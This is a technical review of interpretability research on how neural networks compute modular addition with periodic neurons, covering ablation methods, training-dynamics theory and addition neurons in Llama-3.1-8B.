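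Removing one neuron can also change the logits by more than its useful contribution, because its waves in a alone and b alone no longer help cancel those of other neurons. Averaging the change in the right answer's logit over all pairs removes these unwanted waves and leaves only the neuron's useful contribution. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses this average as one of its measures of how evenly neurons contribute.

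Removing whole groups of neurons is more informative. Under the trigonometric account, deleting the 44 neurons of group 14 would eliminate one frequency, while deleting 44 neurons spread proportionally over all five groups would weaken every frequency by about 10%. Group removal can also give evidence that neurons are dispensable. When Swaroop zeroed all the neurons without a clear frequency at once, accuracy changed by only 0.0004 on average.

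Experiments on language models have found redundancy in some groups of neurons but not in others. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied six neurons that passed a test of necessity as a group. Removing any one of them left the model's prediction almost unchanged, with an average divergence of 0.06 to 0.07 from the original. But in a group involved in copying text from the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

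In deep networks, other components can also hide a deleted component's role by compensating for its removal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites earlier findings that backup attention heads take over from deleted ones and that later layers make up for missing ones. The standard model has no later layer to compensate for deleted neurons. Its logits are a weighted sum of neuron activations, so deleting a group of neurons changes the logits by exactly the sum of the changes from deleting each neuron alone. The effects on loss and accuracy don't simply add in this way.

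### Unusual activations

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such states are common across many intervention methods, and constructed examples in which the altered activations switch on a hidden pathway. The output then appears to confirm the analyst's hypothesis, even though the network normally works differently. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that these states are harmless if they differ from normal ones only in directions that the later computation ignores.

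This risk depends largely on where the intervention is made. Reducing a neuron to its waves in a + b gives it negative values, which ReLU never produces. In the standard model, these values cannot activate anything later in the network, because only fixed matrices follow the neurons. Changes to the embedding or the input weights are riskier because the altered signals still pass through ReLU. In the recurrent network, removing a frequency from an earlier layer also weakened other frequencies, so the cleanest results came from the output layer.

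### Zero or the average

Deleting a neuron usually means setting its activation to zero. For a ReLU neuron, this removes both the average activation and the variation around it. The average is about 0.41 for the neuron that computes ReLU(cos wa + cos wb). Multiplied by the output weights, it gives some answers a fixed advantage on every input, though other neurons may offset this. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average and so removes only the variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads.

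Zeroing neurons instead of replacing their activations with averages can reverse a conclusion about their importance. In some networks trained with AdamW, *Grokking Can Be Steered* found 20 to 50 neurons that were active on every input and that added a constant offset to all the logits, which does not affect the prediction. Zeroing these neurons made them look very important, but replacing their activations with averages changed test accuracy by at most 0.003.

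Setting a neuron's activation to zero and replacing it with its mean have similar effects when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two methods in several language models. The drops had a correlation between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models with near-zero means, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where means were often far from zero. For ReLU neurons in modular addition, mean replacement is the better test of whether a neuron's response to the inputs matters.

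The measured effect of an intervention can also depend on the metric. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that removing some neurons increased the average lead of the right answer but lowered accuracy, and suggests that the removal greatly helped some prompts and left others unaffected. A lower average loss could hide new errors in the same way, so researchers should also report accuracy.

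### Dependence on one trained network

Most of these detailed tests come from a single run. Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits of four networks with other random seeds. Removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁸. This is good evidence that those networks also depend on their key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues do not report repeating the neuron replacement or the ten-direction projection. The recurrent network's removal results also come from one model.

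Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, ran the same network's released weights on inputs that lie between the residues. When they shifted one input around a tiny circle, the output followed an ellipse whose long axis was typically 1.9 to 2.6 times the short one. It would have followed a circle if the layer multiplied waves exactly. For 1% to 21% of the input points, depending on the frequency, the output moved in the opposite direction to the input.

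For frequency 14, these reversals occurred near where a and b are opposite each other on the circle, which is also where the pizza algorithm loses its signal. Fuentes and colleagues found almost no relationship between the distortion and how far the right answer led the others. The network can therefore pass every test of the trigonometric account on the 113 residues even though its neurons only roughly perform the multiplication it describes.

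## Why training produces single-frequency neurons, and when it does not

A network can solve modular addition without single-frequency neurons. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network of squaring neurons that gets every pair right even though the spectrum of its weights is not sparse. A theory therefore has to explain why training tends to produce the sparse solution. Most proofs so far concern networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, trained on the whole table of pairs.

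### Gromov's explicit network

Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. The network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons, no biases, and separate input weights for the two numbers. With w = 2πk/p, a neuron of frequency k has these weights:

- from the first number: cos(wa + α)
- from the second number: cos(wb + β)
- to candidate answer c: cos(wc + α + β).

The phases α and β are random and differ from neuron to neuron. With these phases, the earlier expansion of a squaring neuron becomes

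(cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β))² = 1 + ½ cos(2wa + 2α) + ½ cos(2wb + 2β) + cos(w(a + b) + α + β) + cos(w(a − b) + α − β).

Multiplying this by the output weight, with the rule cos X cos Y = ½ cos(X − Y) + ½ cos(X + Y), splits the neuron's contribution to candidate c into nine waves:

| Angle of the wave | Height | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|
| w(a + b − c) | ½ | 0 |
| w(a + b + c) | ½ | 2α + 2β |
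| w(a − b − c) | ½ | −2β |
| w(a − b + c) | ½ | 2α |
| w(2a − c) | ¼ | α − β |
| w(2a + c) | ¼ | 3α + β |
| w(2b − c) | ¼ | β − α |
| w(2b + c) | ¼ | α + 3β |
| wc | 1 | α + β |

Only the first wave has the same phase in every neuron. Summed over n neurons of one frequency, it reaches a height of n/2. The other eight waves have random phases, so their sums typically grow only in proportion to √n. Adding the first wave, scaled to height 1, over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one.

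Gromov found nearly the same weights in networks trained with plain gradient descent and with AdamW. In most neurons, the output phase was close to the sum of the input phases. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the random-phase construction, which suggests that training balances the phases better than chance. The same weights work with ReLU in a wider network, but Gromov has no proof of this. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar periodic weights in a network of 5,000 neurons that learned to add four numbers modulo 11.

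### Margin maximisation

The construction shows that single-frequency neurons are sufficient. Morwani and colleagues prove that these neurons are also the best choice as measured by the network's margin. The margin for a pair is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and the network's margin is the smallest of these over all pairs. Since larger weights would increase the margin, they compare only networks whose weights have the same total size.

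The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, squaring neurons, no biases and a prime modulus above 2. The network needs at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113. Every such network with the largest possible margin on the full table has two properties:

- Each active neuron has one frequency, shared by its two lists of input weights and its output weights. The three waves have equal height, and the output phase is the sum of the input phases.
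- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The first property, that each neuron uses a single frequency, follows from how a neuron contributes to the right answer's average lead over the wrong ones. At each frequency, its contribution is proportional to the product of three Fourier coefficients, one from each list of weights. The limit on the total size of the weights restricts the sum of the squares of these coefficients. If a neuron divides its power evenly among n frequencies, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √n and each product by a factor of n√n. The n products then add up to 1/√n of what a single frequency would give, or 71% for two frequencies.

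To complete the proof, Morwani and colleagues combine such neurons so that all wrong answers get the same score on every pair, which makes the average lead equal to the smallest one. Their construction uses eight neurons for each frequency, which is why the theorem has a width condition. In practice, narrower networks can behave similarly. Mehendale and Chopra trained a network of 128 squaring neurons modulo 97, and it used about 45 of the 48 frequencies, though the theorem would require 384 neurons.

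An earlier result connects the maximum margin to training. As regularisation becomes very weak, the margin of the network with the lowest possible regularised loss approaches the maximum. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that network, but trained squaring networks came close to the predicted margin, and almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. In ReLU networks trained with ordinary weight decay, the share of power at one frequency was around 0.9, between the values for a cosine (1.00) and a square wave (0.81).

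The theorem's second property, that every frequency appears, may fail under ordinary weight decay, which measures the size of the weights differently. A squaring neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, and the theorem's measure adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, so one large neuron and several small ones with the same total output have the same measured size. Ordinary weight decay penalises squares, so a few large squaring neurons incur a smaller penalty than many small ones with the same total output.

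### Neurons as sample points of an integral

In a transformer with constant attention, both numbers pass through the same weights, so α and β are equal. Calling the shared phase φ, the neuron's input becomes

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ),

and the output phase is 2φ. Yip and colleagues observed that ReLU neurons of one frequency then approximate an integral over all phases:

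∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running over a full circle.

Each neuron acts as one rectangle under a curve. Its phase determines where the network samples the curve, and the size of its weights determines the rectangle's width.

An example with five equally strong neurons at evenly spaced phases illustrates this. Let a = b = 0, so the right answer is c = 0. We ignore the constant factor of 2 in the input.

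| Phase φ | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |
| Output weight to c = 0 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Product | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The products average 0.100. The exact average over the circle is ⅔ divided by 2π, or 0.106, so five neurons already come within 6%.

Other inputs give different errors. The next table shows the error in the output wave as a percentage of the ideal wave's height. For evenly spaced phases, this is the largest error over all inputs, and for random phases it is the root-mean-square error.

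| Neurons | Squaring, even phases | ReLU, even phases | ReLU, random phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 257% | 266% |
| 4 | 100% | 136% | 230% |
| 5 | 0% | 11% | 206% |
| 6 | 0% | 36% | 188% |
| 7 | 0% | 5% | 174% |
| 8 | 0% | 18% | 163% |
| 16 | 0% | 4% | 115% |
| 32 | 0% | 1% | 81% |

When phases are evenly spaced, the error for ReLU neurons falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of neurons, apart from jumps between odd and even counts. From five neurons on, odd counts do better because an even set consists of pairs whose phases differ by half a turn. The absolute-value part of ReLU is the same for both neurons in a pair, so six neurons sample it at only three different points. When phases are random, the error falls much more slowly.

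In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the gaps between neighbouring phases at one frequency averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Gaps between random phases would also have a standard deviation close to their mean, so the phases are not strictly evenly spaced. Yet the measured error of the integral was only 3% to 5% at the four key frequencies. With random phases and equal weights, we would expect about 116 neurons to give an error of around 30% for the absolute-value part that Yip and colleagues measured. The weights must therefore compensate for much of the uneven spacing by being larger where neurons are sparse.

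Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 transformers with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, ignoring neurons dominated by a constant. Of these 100 networks, 78 closely followed the phase-doubling rule at every key frequency. The integral approximation had an error below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in the 100 networks. This is good evidence that the mechanism is common, but about a third of the 151 networks had at least one neuron whose input and output weights had different main frequencies.

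### Biased votes that cancel

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the same cancellation as a majority vote among squaring neurons. With a shared phase φ, one neuron's contribution to the logit of candidate c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets peaks at the correct answer. The second is twice as strong and peaks at the same candidates whatever the inputs are, so it biases each neuron's contribution toward those candidates. The biases cancel within a frequency group if the neurons are equally strong and the sines and cosines of 2φ and 4φ all average to zero. Three evenly spaced phases meet this condition, but four do not because their values of 4φ all coincide, which explains the 100% error in the table above.

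If every frequency is equally represented, the logits of the whole network are proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b],

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the highest peak is at 37, with false peaks about half as high at 87 and 100. The network still chooses 37, and larger weights make it more certain.

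The false peaks are the waves w(2a − c) and w(2b − c) from Gromov's network. Their leftover phases, α − β and β − α, are zero when a and b share the same phase. The waves cancel when the input weights are separate and the phases are independent. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* includes both false peaks in its formula for networks with separate input weights, but the independent phases reported there should remove them.

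*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tested whether networks need a variety of frequencies and phases by building networks of 128 neurons for addition modulo 23, all with weights of the same size. With all 11 frequencies and phases around the whole circle, the loss was 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Using a single frequency raised it to 1.64. Keeping all the frequencies but restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised it to 4.82, above the 3.14 from uniform guessing, because the neurons' biases then mostly point the same way.

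Another experiment supports using squaring neurons as a model of ReLU neurons. A trained ReLU network kept 100% accuracy when its activation function was replaced, without retraining, by |x|, x², x⁴ or eˣ, but accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³. The network therefore depends on the part of the activation function that is the same for x and −x, which ReLU and squaring both have.

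### Competition between frequencies

A neuron with random initial weights contains every frequency, so the theory also has to explain how one comes to dominate. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studies squaring neurons trained on the full table by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The initial weights are so small that the network at first gives all answers almost equal probability. Under these conditions, neurons do not affect one another early in training, and neither do different frequencies within a neuron.

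At a given frequency, let g and h be the heights of the waves in a neuron's input and output weights, and φ and ψ their phases. The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ, which is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase. Up to a constant that sets the speed of training, the wave then changes according to

dg/dt ≈ 2p · g · h · cos D

dh/dt ≈ p · g² · cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p · (4h + g²/h) · sin D.

(The published third equation has a minus sign before g²/h, but the separate equations for φ and ψ imply a plus.) The misalignment moves towards zero under the third equation. Under the first two, an aligned wave grows, and it grows faster the larger it is. If the misalignment is more than a quarter turn, cos D is negative and the wave shrinks until the misalignment falls to a quarter turn.

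Small initial differences in height therefore become large. Suppose that two frequencies in a neuron are perfectly aligned, that g = √2 · h for both, and that one starts 10% higher. Solving the equations shows that the leading wave is twice as high as the other when it has grown tenfold, and 11 times as high when it has grown a hundredfold. The fastest-growing frequency soon accounts for nearly all the neuron's power, even though no frequency suppresses another at this stage.

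The study calls this a lottery because the random initial weights determine which frequency comes to dominate a neuron. It proves that when all frequencies start with the same magnitude, the one closest to alignment dominates with high probability. In simulations where the starting magnitudes also varied, frequencies with a larger starting magnitude and a smaller misalignment did better.

ReLU networks follow this account only approximately. In the study, ReLU neurons that started with a single frequency developed small amounts of other frequencies during training. In the input weights, these were three and five times the main frequency, as in the square-wave weights that Swaroop found. The study proves that the push towards the r-th multiple of the main frequency falls off as 1/r². Squaring neurons are easier to analyse but harder to train, because a few neurons that start well aligned grow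 much faster than the rest and dominate the output.

This analysis describes the weights as waves from the start. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead derive the waves from the training data. For a fixed a, the answer is always b shifted by a. A shift changes a wave's phase but not its frequency, so waves are the patterns that all these shifts preserve. The early gradients depend on the data through these shifts, so each frequency evolves separately.

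Wang and colleagues also add weight decay. For a frequency whose three waves are aligned and equally high, their equations reduce to

dr/dt = C r² − λ r,

where r is the height, λ the weight decay and C a positive constant. The wave grows only if it starts above λ/C, and otherwise it shrinks to zero. In their experiments with GELU neurons, most neurons did shrink towards zero, and those that grew had a clear dominant frequency. This makes it more plausible that shrunken neurons lowered the average periodicity that Manning-Coe and colleagues measured under strong weight decay.

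The networks were trained on 80% of the pairs modulo a prime, with 10% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, they memorised the training data and got no held-out pairs right. With weight decay λ = 0.0001, they generalised but also memorised the random labels. With λ = 0.0005 they generalised without memorising them, and with λ = 0.001 they failed to learn. The derivation requires an activation function that is smooth near zero, so it covers GELU but not ReLU.

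### From addition to other groups

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends the account of training to any finite group, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. The network again has squaring neurons and is trained on the full table, but it has separate weights for the two inputs. In the first stage of training, gradient flow changes only the direction of each weight vector, while every neuron's contribution to the output has a small fixed scale. In the second stage, it changes only the scales.

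By the end of the first stage, each neuron almost surely has the single representation (plus its complex conjugate, if different) and the rank-one matrices described earlier. Each of its three coefficient matrices is also proportional to a product of the other two, which generalises the phase rule for addition. The proof shows that all other stationary points of training are either unstable or reached only from a set of starting points with probability zero. For commutative groups, a neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the nontrivial representations.

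The theorem describes the limit of infinitely long training on a simplified loss, which is accurate while the logits are close to zero. The study proves that training on the real loss stays close to training on the simplified one only over a fixed period, which can be any length if the scale is small enough. The theorem therefore strongly supports the claim that training selects one representation early, but it does not prove that ordinary training always ends with that representation.

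Morwani and colleagues also extend their margin theorem to groups, including the permutation group S₅. The theorem predicts that every nontrivial representation appears somewhere in the network, and this was true of the networks they trained with squaring activations. But the main S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues trained, which used ReLU activations, used only two of the six nontrivial representations. The prediction that each neuron has a single representation holds up better across architectures than the prediction that the layer uses all of them.

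### A single neuron that does not settle on one frequency

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained on modular addition need not end up with a single frequency. The paper considers a network with one ReLU neuron, trained by gradient flow on the full table with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. It refutes the claim that if the neuron is active on at least one pair at the start, the direction of its weights converges with probability 1 to a direction with a single frequency.

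The following example for p = 5 satisfies the conditions of the construction. Both input weights for the number 0 are ½, and all other input weights are −1. The output weight to candidate 0 is −1, and the other output weights are 0. The neuron's input is 1 for the pair (0, 0) and negative for every other pair, so (0, 0) is the only pair it can learn from.

The right answer for (0, 0) is 0, but the neuron lowers that answer's logit. Training reduces the error partly by shrinking the neuron's activation, which reaches zero before the output weight can change sign. The neuron is then inactive on every pair and receives no further gradient, so its final input weights are 0 for the number 0 and −1 for all other numbers. Apart from a constant, this is a single spike, which has equal power at every frequency. With p = 5, each of the two frequencies has half the power, and with p = 113, each of the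 56 frequencies would have 1/56.

Starting points close to this one also fail to reach a single frequency, so the failure has positive probability under random Gaussian weights for every prime from 5 upwards. This refutes any claim that neurons reach a single frequency with probability 1. An appendix, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana reviewed, gives stronger versions. In one, the neuron stays active and memorises the answer to (0, 0) while its weights grow without limit, but its spectrum still becomes flat. Another replaces gradient flow with full-batch gradient descent at a fixed step size. The question remains open for activation functions positive everywhere, such as softplus, and the constructions do not cover Adam, momentum or random batches.

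The counterexample does not show that such failures are common. The main construction and the one with a permanently active neuron both start with exactly one active pair. With independent Gaussian weights, the probability of such a start is at most p²/4^(p − 1), which is about 10% for p = 5 but less than 10⁻⁶³ for p = 113. Neurons could also fail from other starting points, and the proof does not estimate how often.

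The main theorems remain standing because their assumptions exclude this case:

- The margin theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, not one ReLU neuron.
- The competition and group results assume squaring neurons, which are never inactive over a whole range of inputs.
- The analysis by Wang and colleagues assumes small initial weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero.

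The counterexample shows that modular addition, cross-entropy and gradient descent are not always enough to force every neuron into a single frequency. It is consistent with measurements on wide ReLU networks, where a few inactive or unusual neurons make little difference to the total.

### How far the theory applies to transformers

A transformer with constant attention closely resembles the networks in these proofs, which explains why the integral describes Yip and colleagues' trained networks so well.

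The theory of training applies less directly to transformers. In the proofs, each neuron has its own input weights, so early in training it can become tuned to a frequency independently of the others. In a transformer, all neurons receive input from the same embedding, so any change to it affects all of them. Most of the 151 transformers had only three to five key frequencies, whereas the theorems predict that a wide network uses all frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found a similar drop in the number of frequencies when they added a trainable embedding to an MLP. The shared embedding is therefore a plausible cause, but no theorem yet explains why transformers use as many frequencies as they do.

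Small departures from a single frequency can also be useful to a transformer. The second wave that Yip and colleagues found at twice the main frequency compensates for the pizza formula's uneven factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, by adding a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) to it. Since

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| ≈ 0.64 + 0.42 cos(w(a − b)),

apart from smaller terms, the second wave cancels much of the variation and makes the signal more even. In their main network, the clock formula, which has no such factor, explained 98% of the variance in the logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. A theory that treats everything outside the main frequency as noise would miss this correction.

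The standard model departs further from the assumptions. It trains on only 30% of the pairs, and its attention weights change with the input, so some neurons receive products of waves as well as sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* examined a two-layer network trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. By the end of memorisation, a leading frequency had begun to emerge in its neurons, along with noise at other frequencies that weight decay later removed. This fits an early competition followed by a cleanup, but the evidence comes from one small network without attention. None of the theorems covers a transformer that learns its attention pattern at the same time as its neurons.

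## Periodic neurons in pretrained language models

At least one group of neurons in a pretrained language model resembles those in a network trained on a single table of sums, even though the language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with grammar, facts and computer code. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that respond periodically to the sum of two numbers, and showed that the model depends on them.

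They tested the model on ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, and on questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, such as "what month is six months after August?" The calendar and clock questions require addition modulo 12, 7 and 24. The model answered 82% to 97% of them correctly when the offset was at most one full cycle, but it does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24.

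### Finding the addition neurons

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so Feucht and colleagues first looked for where the sum appears. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the model's internal vector. Copying the vector's components along those directions from one prompt to another should change the answer predictably. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

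At the last position of the prompt, just before the layer 18 MLP, copying the starting point or the offset worked in 93% to 99% of tests on the calendar and clock questions. Just after that MLP, copying the starting month mostly failed, but copying the answer worked. This MLP must therefore do much of the adding.

They then scored each neuron in the layer by how much of its output goes into the directions that hold the answer:

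ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖,

where d is the neuron's vector of output weights and R projects it onto those directions. With 16 directions out of 4,096, a random vector would score about 0.06. Feucht and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it for addition, or 0.2% of the layer. The same cutoff gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

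### Periods and groups

Ordinary addition has no modulus, so these neurons are easier to describe by their period, the number of steps in one cycle. Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same sum. The averages rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Selecting the neurons by output weights alone did not guarantee that their activations would be periodic.

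These class averages are less clean than those for modular addition, where every class contains each value of a exactly once. Here, the sum 4 has only three pairs and the sum 101 has a hundred. A wave that depends on a alone averages to exactly zero only if the number of pairs in the class is a multiple of its period.

The output weights give the same groups. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read waves of each period from the model's internal vector, and each neuron's output weights aligned best with the probes for its own period. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar items, also recovered the groups when applied to the output weights, with 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity as the distance. Nanda and colleagues found the same kind of agreement between activations and output weights in the standard model.

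All six periods divide 100, so the neurons' waves have frequencies 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 in addition modulo 100. These waves have the same values at 14 and 114. This fits an odd result from the copying experiments, in which the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose when Feucht and colleagues copied the answer to "six months after August" into an addition prompt.

The layer is gated, so each activation is the product of two projections of the input. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons depend mostly on one input through the gate and on the other through the second projection. In one neuron with period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other projection responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. The activation is then the product of a wave in each input, as the trigonometric identities require. For ordinary addition, both projections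 of every neuron respond to both numbers.

It takes several neurons to represent the sum's remainder modulo each period. For example, the six neurons with period 5 have output weights that point in different directions in a plane. Their activations scale these weights so that the total points towards the sum's remainder modulo 5.

### Keeping, zeroing and reversing the neurons

Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 neurons in three ways. They set every other neuron in layer 18 to zero, set only the 28 to zero, or reversed the signs of the 28 activations. The table gives the model's accuracy:

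| Task and offset | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Months, 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Months, 13–24 | 65% | 71% | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| Weekdays, 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Weekdays, 8–14 | 68% | 58% | 29% | 17% | 14% |
| Hours, 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Hours, 24–48 | 69% | 52% | 30% | 12% | 4% |

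The first two tests together are strong evidence that these neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to the task. But the other 31 layers stayed intact throughout, and accuracy was still well above chance with the 28 neurons zeroed, so other parts of the model must also contribute. When only those 28 were kept, most of the addition errors involved two large numbers, which suggests that the cutoff missed some neurons with long periods.

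Reversing the signs does more damage than zeroing because it shifts each wave by half a cycle. For example, the two neurons with period 2 then favour odd answers where they should favour even ones. One of them always has a negative activation, so mean ablation would be a cleaner test of its response to the sum than zeroing.

### Why months use base 10

To find the month six months after August, Llama appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February in later layers. It reuses its mechanism for ordinary addition, even though months repeat every 12 steps. The periods in that mechanism suit decimal numbers because waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on a number's last digit.

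The copying experiments support this account. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer directions from month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the sum before wrapping around at 12, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Two month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though the answer to both was March, which would be impossible if the directions held only waves of period 12. Copying from addition prompts into month questions also worked, with 6 + 8 producing February.

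The model's errors are also consistent with it adding the numbers first and then converting the sum to a month. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum had to wrap around. If it rotated around a circle of months, wrapping should make no difference. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, copying the answer directions into an addition prompt produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model therefore often fails when converting the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

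They also did not test why training leads to this reuse. One plausible reason is that text contains far more ordinary numbers than sums of months, so the model already has a general adder and only has to learn the conversion.

The results are least consistent for weekdays. The copying results fit best if Monday is numbered 5, but changing the waves directly worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this discrepancy. The results of zeroing the neurons do not depend on the numbering.

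### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent months and weekdays as circles. They also tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles. At the word for the starting day, they moved the model's internal vector to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

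This is compatible with base-10 addition, because the two studies looked at different stages. Engels and colleagues intervened on the day or month word, before the models copied its information to the end of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues also found circles at that word, but at the last position they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the answer had emerged at layer 18. The circle seems to represent the month before and after the addition, but not during it.

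A model can also have a circle without being able to do the calculation. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied seven cyclic tasks in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, including weekdays, months and musical notes. For each task, they searched one layer for a small set of neurons that could preserve the answer. Pairs of sets had a median Jaccard similarity (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) of 0.122. At that similarity, two sets of equal size share about 22% of their neurons. In Llama, the month neurons are a subset of the addition neurons, with a similarity of 16/28, or 0.57.

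The low overlap does not show that Qwen uses a separate mechanism for each task. If several sets of neurons can do the same job, a search that stops at one sufficient set can pick different neurons each time, and only three of the seven sets kept at least 80% of the layer's effect on new prompts. Desai and Pendharkar also zeroed one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, then replaced the zeros with those neurons' activations from the first task. This repaired much more of the damage when both prompts asked for the same shift, such as two steps forward, than when the shifts differed. Both kinds of replacement came from a task with a circular representation, so that representation alone could not determine whether the repair worked.

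### The case against single neurons

The Llama addition neurons may be unusually easy to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, the same number as in the standard model. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an analyst can infer little from its activity about what the model is processing.

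A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but they interfere little if only a few features are active at once. To separate them, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ is the non-negative strength of feature i. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so most features are zero for any given input. They trained versions with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

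Bricken and colleagues also argue that neurons can respond to unrelated inputs without superposition. Suppose that a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and that four equally common inputs each require a different next word. If the neuron turns on for only one input, the lowest possible average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it turns on for two, the lowest possible loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two inputs even if they are unrelated.

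Grokked networks have much less need than language models to mix features in a single neuron. The standard grokked model has 512 neurons for five key frequencies, which need only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each. These sines and cosines are also active on nearly every input, whereas superposition works best for features that are rarely active together. Single-frequency neurons in a grokked network are therefore weak evidence that language models have them too.

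Circular features cause another problem, because no single direction can represent a circle. If Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, and only the sine distinguishes them. Engels and colleagues found circular features by clustering autoencoder features with similar directions. They also question whether individual autoencoder features are the right units of analysis. But they found few other interpretable features of more than one dimension, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

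### The case for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether autoencoders give smaller circuits, meaning the sets of components that account for a behaviour. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "the parents". They used four sentence templates, each with 300 sentence pairs for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it.

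They ranked the neurons or autoencoder features by estimated influence, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their averages. The outcome m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. A circuit C is scored by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component under study replaced by its average. Completeness is the same ratio with everything except the circuit kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so it is enough to produce the behaviour and nothing outside it helps.

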